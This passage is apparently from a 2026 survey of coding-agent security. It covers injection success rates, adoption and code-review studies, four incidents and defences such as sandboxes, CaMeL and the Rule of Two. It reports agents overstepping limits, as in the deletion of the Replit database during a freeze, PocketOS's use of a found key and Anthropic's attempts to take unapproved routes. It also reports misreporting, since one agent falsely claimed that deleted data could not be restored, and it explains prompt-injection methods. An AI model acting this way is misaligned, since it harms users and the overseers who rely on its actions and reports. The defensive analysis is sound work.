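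Some developers publish success rates for attacks on their own models. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, reports that 88% of injections were blocked, according to Maloyan and Namiot. They treat the figure with caution because it comes from the company's internal benchmark. It is also too old to describe current models.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on whether the attackers tailored it to their target. Xie and colleagues also ran attacks adapted from three older benchmarks against Sonnet 4.5 in the newer version of Cline. None worked, while their own tailored attack worked every time. A developer who had tested only with the older attacks could have published a success rate of 0% for an agent that a determined attacker could always take over. Maloyan and Namiot report a similar gap for programs that detect injections. Attackers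 got past them less than 12% of the time in the original evaluations, but 78% to 93% of the time after adapting to the detector.

The number of attempts also matters, as it does when an agent reads many hostile documents. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. The chance is lower if successes cluster in a few situations, and a card that gives only the rate per attempt does not show how much the successes cluster.

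Small tests can also produce zeros by chance. When none of ten attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The zeros for Sonnet 4.6 are stronger evidence when combined. If Xie and colleagues made all ten attempts on each of the four agents, and the true rate was the same in each, the 40 failures lower that limit to about 7%, though only for this one attack.

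Finally, an attack's success rate depends on the product as well as the model. Sonnet 4.5 followed the hostile tool in every attempt with the newer version of Cline and in none with the newer version of Claude Code. A system card should therefore specify whether the developer tested the model alone or with the safeguards that customers get, and whether customers can switch those safeguards off. Even tests of the full product would miss flaws like the one AIR found, unless the testers also attacked the harness.

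### The same attacks without an agent

Several of these attacks would be much less effective against a one-shot generator. The table assumes that the generator's reply is plain text and that nobody runs it automatically.

| Attack on an agent | What remains against a one-shot generator |
|---|---|
| Hostile guidance file | Possibly bad code in the reply, if the coding tool adds the file to the prompt |
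| Harmful setup notes in a project | Nothing unless the developer follows the notes or the model repeats them |
| Hostile issue in an automated workflow | A misleading reply, which could reveal only what was in the prompt |
| Instructions left for a later agent run | Nothing, because the generator writes no files |
| Hostile connected tool | Nothing, because the generator calls no tools |
| Swapped plugin | Nothing through the model, although ordinary code editors also load plugins |

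The attacks with no counterpart in one-shot generation depend on the agent's ability to call tools or leave files behind. If Xie and colleagues had sent the maze game request to the same models without tools, the attacker would have had nowhere to put the hostile text, and the reply could not have started a command.

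## Coding agents in use: adoption, review and accidents

Researchers studying ordinary projects, unlike those who stage attacks, first have to work out which changes an agent wrote. They often can, because many agents sign their work. Code copied from a chat window has no such signature, so the data on everyday use describe agents far better than one-shot generators.

### Counting agents on GitHub

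Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of 63 coding agents on 21 February 2026. They looked for guidance or settings files such as `CLAUDE.md`, commits (saved versions of the code) with an agent named as an author, branch names with prefixes such as `copilot/`, and labels on pull requests. They also read each project's `.gitignore`, which lists files to leave out of the shared code, because some developers use an agent but keep its files private.

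The file search found 15,467 projects. Traces in commits and pull requests revealed 12,951 more among the other 112,551. Together these make up 22.20% of the sample. The same team had earlier estimated 15–20%.

The study also gives a higher estimate of 28.66%, which allows for hidden use. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If projects without such files hide their agent commits equally often, the 12,951 are 61.03% of the true number, which would be about 21,220. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, and it is hard to check because the projects in question show no traces.

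False alarms are a smaller problem. In a manual check of 397 flagged commits, 8 were clearly wrong and 19 were borderline. Missed cases are harder to count because developers can switch the signatures off or commit an agent's work under their own names. In a companion paper by Robbes and colleagues, an October 2025 GitHub search found about 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's usual address but only 305 with Codex's. A search for branch names beginning with `codex/` found 2.1 million matches. A study that looked only at commit signatures would therefore count most of Codex's work as human.

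A project counts as an adopter if it has a single trace of an agent, so the 22% doesn't measure how much code agents write. Among projects with agent files, visible agent commits and at least ten commits since adoption, about 24% had an agent's help with more than one commit in five. The sample leaves out private code and small experiments because every project needed at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits.

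### A company that doubled its output

Private companies can record the use of AI tools directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

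The table compares the early figures with those at the end of the study. The first row covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment in a review | about 39% | about 21% |
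| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, but AI tools may not have caused all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and controlled for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the estimate fell to 1.46 times. Two stricter methods found average increases after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, which could explain part of the increase.

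Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, roughly nine times as many went without human review. By the same calculation, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers did more work even though they covered a smaller share of the company's output.

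He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but little evidence about security. A `get_upload` that leaks files works normally for honest users, so nobody has a reason to reverse it until someone finds the flaw. The study had no data on security incidents. It also counted any use of Cursor or Claude Code as adoption, so its results don't separate agents' work from simple code completion.

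### How much of agents' work people review

The decline in review is less uniform in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such signs was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

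Two other studies seem to conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without a review, whether a person or an agent had written it. Both findings could be true if a minority of busy projects produce most of the unreviewed changes, because *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project first, which keeps the largest projects from dominating its result.

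Some projects appear to choose which of an agent's changes to review by the type of change. Among projects that merge work without review, the unreviewed share of agents' pull requests was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rates ranged from 8% to 14%. Choosing this way saves time, but a change's label describes what it is meant to do, which may differ from what it does. If an agent removed the path check while tidying `uploads.py`, it would still label the change as refactoring.

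Merging speed is a poor guide to how carefully people review code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than people's, yet those from four of the five drew more comments. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than similar-sized ones by the same author in the same month. Developers may give agents easier tasks, which would make the agents' work look quick to approve in a comparison without such controls.

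### Security flaws in agents' changes

The two largest comparisons of agents' and people's code have conflicting results. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used text patterns to search 8,933 pull requests, written between December 2024 and July 2025, for eight types of weakness. At least one pattern matched in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The difference was mainly because agents' pull requests had fewer passwords written into the code and fewer calls that run text as a program.

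Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found the opposite. They followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and ran the scanner Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit. Agents' changes introduced more security weaknesses than people's, and more known vulnerabilities in the packages the projects depend on. Agents' merged code needed corrective work at a 46% higher rate than people's, although the overall rate of later changes was similar.

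These studies may cover largely different agents. Codex wrote about 59% of the agent pull requests that Kraishan scanned, and only 2.5% of its pull requests matched a pattern. The figure for Claude Code was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. Xia and Miller identified agents by the names, addresses and signatures in commits, where Codex leaves few traces, so they may have counted some of Codex's code as human. Their agent group probably contains relatively more of Claude Code's work.

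Size also matters, because a longer change has more places for a pattern to match. The median Claude Code pull request in Kraishan's data had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line of added code, the differences between all the groups were negligible.

Neither method is good at finding a missing check. Kraishan's patterns can flag a risky way of opening a file, but they can't detect whether an earlier line checks that the path is safe. An early version of the path traversal pattern also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The scan included pull requests that projects never merged. Its results are best read as a count of suspicious constructions.

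Smaller studies suggest where the flaws are. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 new Semgrep findings in 675 security-related pull requests. The issues in Copilot's accepted changes were mainly path traversal and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code. By contrast, *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which close without discussion, caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities. Some of these may still have added flaws, because a pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another also has a net change of zero.

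Revert rates vary as much between products as the scan results do. In Kraishan's data, developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of those by Devin, Cognition's agent. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were not clearly different from people's. The tasks were not randomly assigned, so a low rate could reflect easier tasks.

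### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argued that projects should stop requiring people to review most changes. He thinks agents can find defects, enforce style, explain code to colleagues and keep a team informed more cheaply than people can. He also thinks it is a mistake to have agents write code and people check it. A long, plausible change can hide errors from a reviewer, who approves it because it looks right and the tests pass. The queue for human review also grows as agents write more code.

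The company data support the second half of this argument. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment but commented on the same number as before. Human review was imperfect even before agents. Monperrus cites a conclusion from work at Microsoft that reviews seldom catch deep logical errors.

Monperrus's case that agents review well enough to take over is weaker. Much of his evidence is agents' scores on SWE-bench, but a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has written a test for. He also cites studies in which models write review comments about as good as people's, but a good comment on one flaw does not show how many others the model missed.

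He accepts that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and proposes several different reviewers that must all approve. If three reviewers each miss 40% of flaws independently, only 6.4% of flaws get past all three, but if they share the same blind spots, 40% still do. Using models from different companies might help, but in the package-name experiments five models invented 104 of the same names, so different models can make the same mistakes.

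An attacker can also put instructions to the reviewing agent in the code under review. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this problem and that human reviewers don't face it. This is a strong reason to keep people involved in review when strangers can submit changes, particularly if the agent's approval is enough to merge them.

Monperrus's proposal is milder than his title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person has to be legally responsible. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to recognise a risky change. A short `get_upload` function looks like an ordinary feature, which he would leave to agents. If the reviewing agent doesn't notice the missing path check, it has no reason to ask a person for help.

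Xia and Miller offer some indirect evidence for keeping human review. Each additional 10 percentage points in a project's share of unreviewed merges was associated with about a 6% higher maintenance burden from agents' code. But projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would plant known flaws in real pull requests and compare people, agents and both together at catching them.

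People may be no more attentive when they approve an agent's individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of approval prompts and that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published these figures while announcing a replacement for the prompts.

### Four accidents

Most accounts of accidents come from the people involved, who may want to explain their own part in them. The table gives the main facts of four cases.

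| Case | Task | Access | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build a business app | The app's live database | The agent deleted records during a freeze on changes | Records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, which the user later restored |
| Nx, August 2025 | None; developers were installing a build tool | Files on the developers' computers | Malware collected credentials and ordered installed agents to look for more | More than 2,000 distinct credentials |
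| Cline, February 2026 | Sort new issues | A shell in an automated workflow | The agent followed instructions in an issue title | A publishing key, which an attacker used to release an altered version of Cline |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work on a test system | A key in an unrelated file | The agent deleted a storage volume | The live database and its backups, which the hosting company later recovered |

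#### Errors without an attacker

Nobody attacked the agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases. Jason Lemkin, the investor who was building the app with Replit's agent, described the deletion in posts on X. He had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

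Lemkin and Masad agree on the main event, but the agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin then restored it, so anyone who relied on the agent's account would have overestimated the loss.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem on the test system. He said it then found a key for the hosting company Railway in another file and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and also Railway's design, which allowed a key he had created to manage web addresses to delete data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stressed that the key carried full permissions, so the two accounts differ more about who was responsible than about what happened.

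Agents' "confessions" make such stories memorable. Aembit, a company that sells access controls, writes of an agent that "guessed, overreached, acted without being asked" and then admitted it. A model generates a confession like any other text, from the conversation so far. The confession may describe the error correctly, but it is not a record of why the model chose the earlier action. The harness's log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did.

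Anthropic describes similar errors that its own software blocked inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full control of the account. The first error resembles the PocketOS case, because the agent responded to a failed step by trying another route that its user had not authorised. Agents can also recover from failed tests by trying another route.

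A one-shot generator could have suggested a command that deletes a database, but a person would have had to run it on the live system to cause the Replit loss. The generator could not have caused the PocketOS loss in the same way, because it could not have searched the files and found the key.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also required tools that one-shot generators lack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test took part in the break-in, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

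#### Hostile input

Cline's developers used an agent to sort the issues that strangers filed on its public project. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in an issue title could make that agent install an attacker's code. The attacker could then reach the keys that the project used to release new versions. Khan reported the flaw privately before publishing it. Someone later published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent.

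The title of the LWN report on this case refers to 4,000 compromised machines. That figure is based on downloads during the roughly eight hours that the altered version was available. Some computers may have downloaded it more than once, and automated systems also download packages. OpenClaw is not malware in itself, although nobody who updated Cline had asked for it. The incident was serious mainly because the attacker could have installed something much worse.

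If Cline had sent each issue title to a one-shot generator and used the reply only as a label, the attacker could have made the model mislabel an issue, but the model could not have installed code or reached the release keys.

#### Theft of stored credentials

The Nx attack also began with a malicious title, but it exploited an ordinary programming error rather than a language model. According to Nx, an automated workflow inserted the title of a pull request into a shell command without sanitizing it. Attackers used this error to steal the project's publishing key, then released versions of Nx that contained malware.

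The malware used conventional code to search for keys and passwords. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, started them with their permission prompts switched off, and instructed them to list sensitive files. It published the results in new projects on the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian, a security firm, analysed those projects and counted more than 2,000 credentials.

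A one-shot generator would have been useless for the file search in the Nx attack, but much of the theft needed no model. The attackers were already running code on the victims' computers, and that code could read the stored credentials. The agents gave the attackers a convenient extra search tool. Counting the whole attack as an agent accident would exaggerate the agents' part.

### Why the cases give no accident rate

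Four cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the total number of agent runs, and nobody publishes a full count of either.

Selective reporting makes it harder to infer a rate from the news. If agents wrongly deleted data in one run in a million and one victim in a hundred wrote about it, a billion runs would produce 1,000 deletions and ten public reports. If the rate were ten times higher but only one victim in a thousand wrote about it, there would also be ten reports. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their losses, while a dramatic story about an agent that admits its mistake spreads easily.

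Even large internal samples can have this problem. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions by hand, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of them. But the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share data. The share among all sessions is probably far lower, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

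*VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech tally of 74 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that researchers had traced to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. The number depends on how many tools leave traces and how hard people look for them. Determining whether the tools make more mistakes per line than people do would also require knowing how much code the tools wrote.

It can also be unclear whether an agent caused an accident. *VibeGuard* attributes the leak of Claude Code's source code, which circulated in March 2026, to an error in its packaging settings. In late 2025, the head of the Claude Code team had said that the tool wrote all of his own contributions to it. That makes an agent's involvement plausible but does not establish who or what wrote the faulty setting.

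These gaps bias comparisons between agents and one-shot generators. When an agent deletes a database, its log records the command, and news reports name the company that made the agent. When a developer pastes a harmful command from a chat window, the computer records only that the developer ran it, and the developer may never mention the chat. Accidents with one-shot code are therefore probably even less visible than accidents with agents.

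## Tests of measures that limit what an agent can do

A one-shot generator is hard to turn against its user because it only returns text, holds no keys, cannot contact anyone, and cannot act directly on what it reads. Developers can restore each of these properties to an agent with ordinary software that enforces limits regardless of the model's output. David C recommends relying more on such limits than on trying to keep hostile text away from the model. Filters that look for hostile text tend to do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

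### Keeping actions inside a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what an agent can do. Containers and similar tools rely on the operating system's kernel, the core that controls access to files and networks, to enforce these restrictions. The agent shares the kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder.

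Coding agents differ widely in how much isolation they provide. When Barbaste and colleagues compared sandboxes in July 2026, Codex had the most thorough one. On Linux, it can give a command a restricted view of the files and no network access. It also keeps the folders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, even inside a project that the agent may edit. This prevents an injected instruction from loosening the agent's own settings, as one did in GitHub Copilot in 2025. Claude Code has a sandbox that the user must switch on, and Mistral Vibe had none. Five of the 13 systems that Rombaut studied, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, run every command in a container and never expose the user's files directly.

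*SideKernel* (2026) reports that most people who use coding agents do not run a sandbox, but calls its evidence anecdotal.

The computing overhead looks manageable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews one system that isolates an agent's components from each other and adds less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Another saves and restores the agent's state in a few milliseconds. A third wraps actions in reversible units, and in its developers' own evaluation it intercepted every high-risk command and undid every action it tried to reverse. Reversal could have saved the records in the Replit case if the system had covered the database, but it cannot make a password secret again after the agent has published it.

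For the upload project, the natural boundary for a sandbox is the project folder. That boundary protects the developer's other files, but the agent can still read the website's keys, which are in the folder's `.env` file.

### Credentials that expire

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends replacing agents' permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. It also advises giving each agent only the privileges its task requires and preventing it from changing them.

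OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, extends this idea from access to autonomy. Its list for agentic applications introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. For example, an agent that sorts issues would have no shell access.

For the upload project, the developer could issue a key that lets the agent open pull requests in that project only, doesn't let it merge them, and expires after an hour. With only that key, a hijacked agent couldn't read the developer's private projects or release a new version of the website. But the agent could still use other keys it finds, as happened at PocketOS. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions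 its holder is authorised to take.

The developer therefore also has to remove `.env` from the agent's copy of the project or replace its contents with test values. The agent then cannot check anything that depends on the real services, and someone has to grant more access when a task turns out to need it.

### Closing the network

An agent without a network connection cannot send stolen data anywhere during its run, but it also cannot download packages or read current documentation. Developers therefore often want partial access. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that can restrict which hosts a program contacts and which kinds of web request it makes. The sandbox can also withdraw network access when a program finishes setting up and starts running untrusted code.

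Such rules need care because an agent can read from a site and leak data through the same site. The agent reads the issue from GitHub and would publish the keys there, so a list of permitted hosts could not allow one and block the other. A rule that lets the agent read issues but not open pull requests could, though a person would then have to publish the change. The timing of the restrictions also matters. If installing packages counts as setup, a malicious package has network access when its code first runs. The Australian guidance recommends human approval before an agent sends data out of a network, but the value of that approval depends on how carefully the person checks the request.

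An agent may work nearly as well without network access if everything it needs is already installed. The agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark worked offline, and most of their solutions passed the functional tests. But blocking network access doesn't prevent harmful changes to the project's own code, as NVIDIA's test of Codex showed.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Keeping untrusted text separate from the agent's choice of actions is the hardest property to restore. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and chooses the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

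In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program before anyone's data arrives. Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the newest issue by editing `uploads.py`. A simplified program might be:

```python
issue = read_issue("newest")
code = read_file("uploads.py")
fixed = quarantined_model("Fix the reported bug.", issue, code)
write_file("uploads.py", fixed)
open_pull_request(title="Fix newest issue", body=issue.title)
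```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model never receives the contents of `issue`, `code` or `fixed`. The quarantined model reads the stranger's hidden comment but can only return text. Even if it follows the comment and returns a request for `.env`, no line in the program opens that file, and the model's reply cannot add one.

Each value also carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits all their origins, so

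origins(fixed) = origins(issue) ∪ origins(code) = {stranger, project}.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a set of Python functions. If the program had a legitimate reason to read `.env`, such as checking a setting, a policy could still block any pull request whose text depends on that file. Without the policy, the quarantined model could copy a key into its answer, and the program would publish that answer as planned.

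Private information can still leak if labels follow data but ignore which branch the program took. If a program posts reply A when a setting is on and reply B when it is off, the reply reveals the setting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an injected answer picks the branch according to private notes, so an observer learns something about the notes.

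### What CaMeL stopped and what it cost

AgentDojo, the usual test for such systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software, and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal for the same software gives 949 test cases that include an attack.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared an undefended agent with agents protected by CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT and their own design, CapLite. They used 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's model writes rules or a plan that limits its later tool calls. In CapLite, the model commits to every action that changes something before it reads any results, and ordinary code checks that the user's request states each recipient, amount or destination.

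| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

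CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Under attack, it used about six times as many tokens per completed task. (Its higher completion rate under attack is no sign that attacks help. The office tasks make up 41% of the ordinary tasks but 59% of the attacked ones.)

Inactivity may explain part of CaMeL's protection, but not most of it. An agent that does nothing cannot carry out an attack, and with one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. But CaMeL made some change in 26.2% of attacked runs, or about 3,650. Even if all 20 successful attacks were among those runs, the attack success rate in them would be only 0.55%.

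Progent's rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard's plans on 13 and DRIFT's on 11, because the models wrote faulty limits. A faulty CaMeL program usually caused the task to fail instead of letting an attack succeed.

CaMeL seems to reduce the success rate of stronger models less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five hosted models in a setting where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write code for results it will never see. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based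 on prompts or filters.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and gave CaMeL no policies, which isolates the effect of fixing the plan. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.2% on average. All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The first agent included text from a website in its instructions to the second, whose privileged model treated it as a trusted request. No attack succeeded once the researchers passed such text through a separate channel. A coding agent that delegates work to helper agents would need the same precaution.

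With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so on this test a developer would accept CaMeL's drawbacks for no measured gain. The reason to use CaMeL would then be to stop attacks that the test doesn't contain. AgentDojo's attacks are largely fixed in advance, and in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers who could adapt had some success against every model. CaMeL's limit on adding tool calls doesn't depend on how persuasive the hostile text is.

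### Why coding is a difficult case

AgentDojo has no software repair tasks, so these results don't show how much a coding agent would lose. The upload example suggests the loss could be large. In the earlier run, the agent opened `errors.py` because a test failed. A CaMeL program would have to include that step before the test ran. The program could send the test output to the quarantined model, save the revised function, and repeat this three times, but it could repair only files it had already named.

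The program could instead let the quarantined model choose the next file to read. That would restore much of the agent's flexibility, but the stranger's comment could then lead the model to choose `.env`, and only a policy would prevent the theft of its contents.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that agents built for arbitrary tasks are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend narrower agents in which untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action. Two of their six patterns are CaMeL's approach and Willison's pair of models. In a third, simpler pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results. A fourth fixes the list of tool calls in advance but lets untrusted text fill in their contents. A fifth sends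 each document to a separate model call that can return only a limited answer, such as yes or no. The sixth removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer, in case the request was hostile.

For a coding agent, they compare three designs without testing them:

- The agent asks before sensitive actions. This is tiring, and a hijacked agent can avoid the question by adding an `import` line for a malicious package and leaving the developer to install it.
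- The agent can use only trusted documentation and code when it takes sensitive actions. This is somewhat safer but severely limits what it can do.
- A quarantined model converts untrusted documentation or code into a strict format, such as a list of functions whose names have at most 30 characters. They consider this the safest of the three.

The third design could harm code quality. The list of functions given to the main model might include a library's function for joining paths but omit the documentation's warning against using it on names from visitors. The design also suits documentation better than bug reports, few of which can be reduced to a list of functions.

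### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines the measures into a rule for each session. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but its third property also covers changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a database.

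Meta's coding example removes the first property by restricting an agent with access to production systems to material filtered by author. For the upload project, that would rule out issues from strangers. The developer could instead remove the second property by running the agent on a copy of the project without `.env`. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could research on the internet first, then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems.

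Meta expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact" when the agent cannot reach sensitive data or systems. That is too optimistic for code, because the stranger can still have the agent remove the path check, which does damage once the developer merges the change into the live website. If the website's code counts as a sensitive system, fixing a stranger's issue always involves all three properties and so always needs supervision. Meta also states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent with no untrusted input could satisfy the rule and still delete a live database.

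### The upload project under each measure

The table shows what each measure does on its own against two requests that a stranger might hide in an issue, and against a package name that the model invents and an attacker has registered.

| Measure | Publish `.env` | Remove the path check | Install the invented package | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the project folder | Still possible, as `.env` is inside | Still possible | Malware runs but cannot reach other files | Setup and some computing time |
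| Short-lived key, and test values in `.env` | Nothing valuable to publish | Still possible | Malware finds no valuable keys in the project | No checks against real services |
| No network | Blocked during the run | Still possible | Download fails | No new packages or documentation, and a person must publish the change |
| CaMeL | Blocked unless the program reads `.env` and no policy stops it | Still possible | Still possible if the privileged model invented the name | Less freedom to change course |

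Combining the measures would stop the theft of the keys and contain the package, but none of them would protect the path check, because the agent's job is to edit `uploads.py`. CapLite has the same gap because it does not restrict free text, such as the body of a message, and new code would have to be passed as free text. A CaMeL policy could forbid writing code that depends on the stranger's issue, but then the agent could not use the bug report to fix the bug.

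The path check can also be missing from `get_upload` when there has been no attack, and a sandbox around the agent does not protect the website once the vulnerable function runs there.

The developer can also put the website in a sandbox and limit it to the files it needs. A request for `../../etc/passwd` would then fail even without the path check. But if the website reads its keys from `.env`, the sandbox has to allow access to that file, and a request with a crafted file name could still return it.
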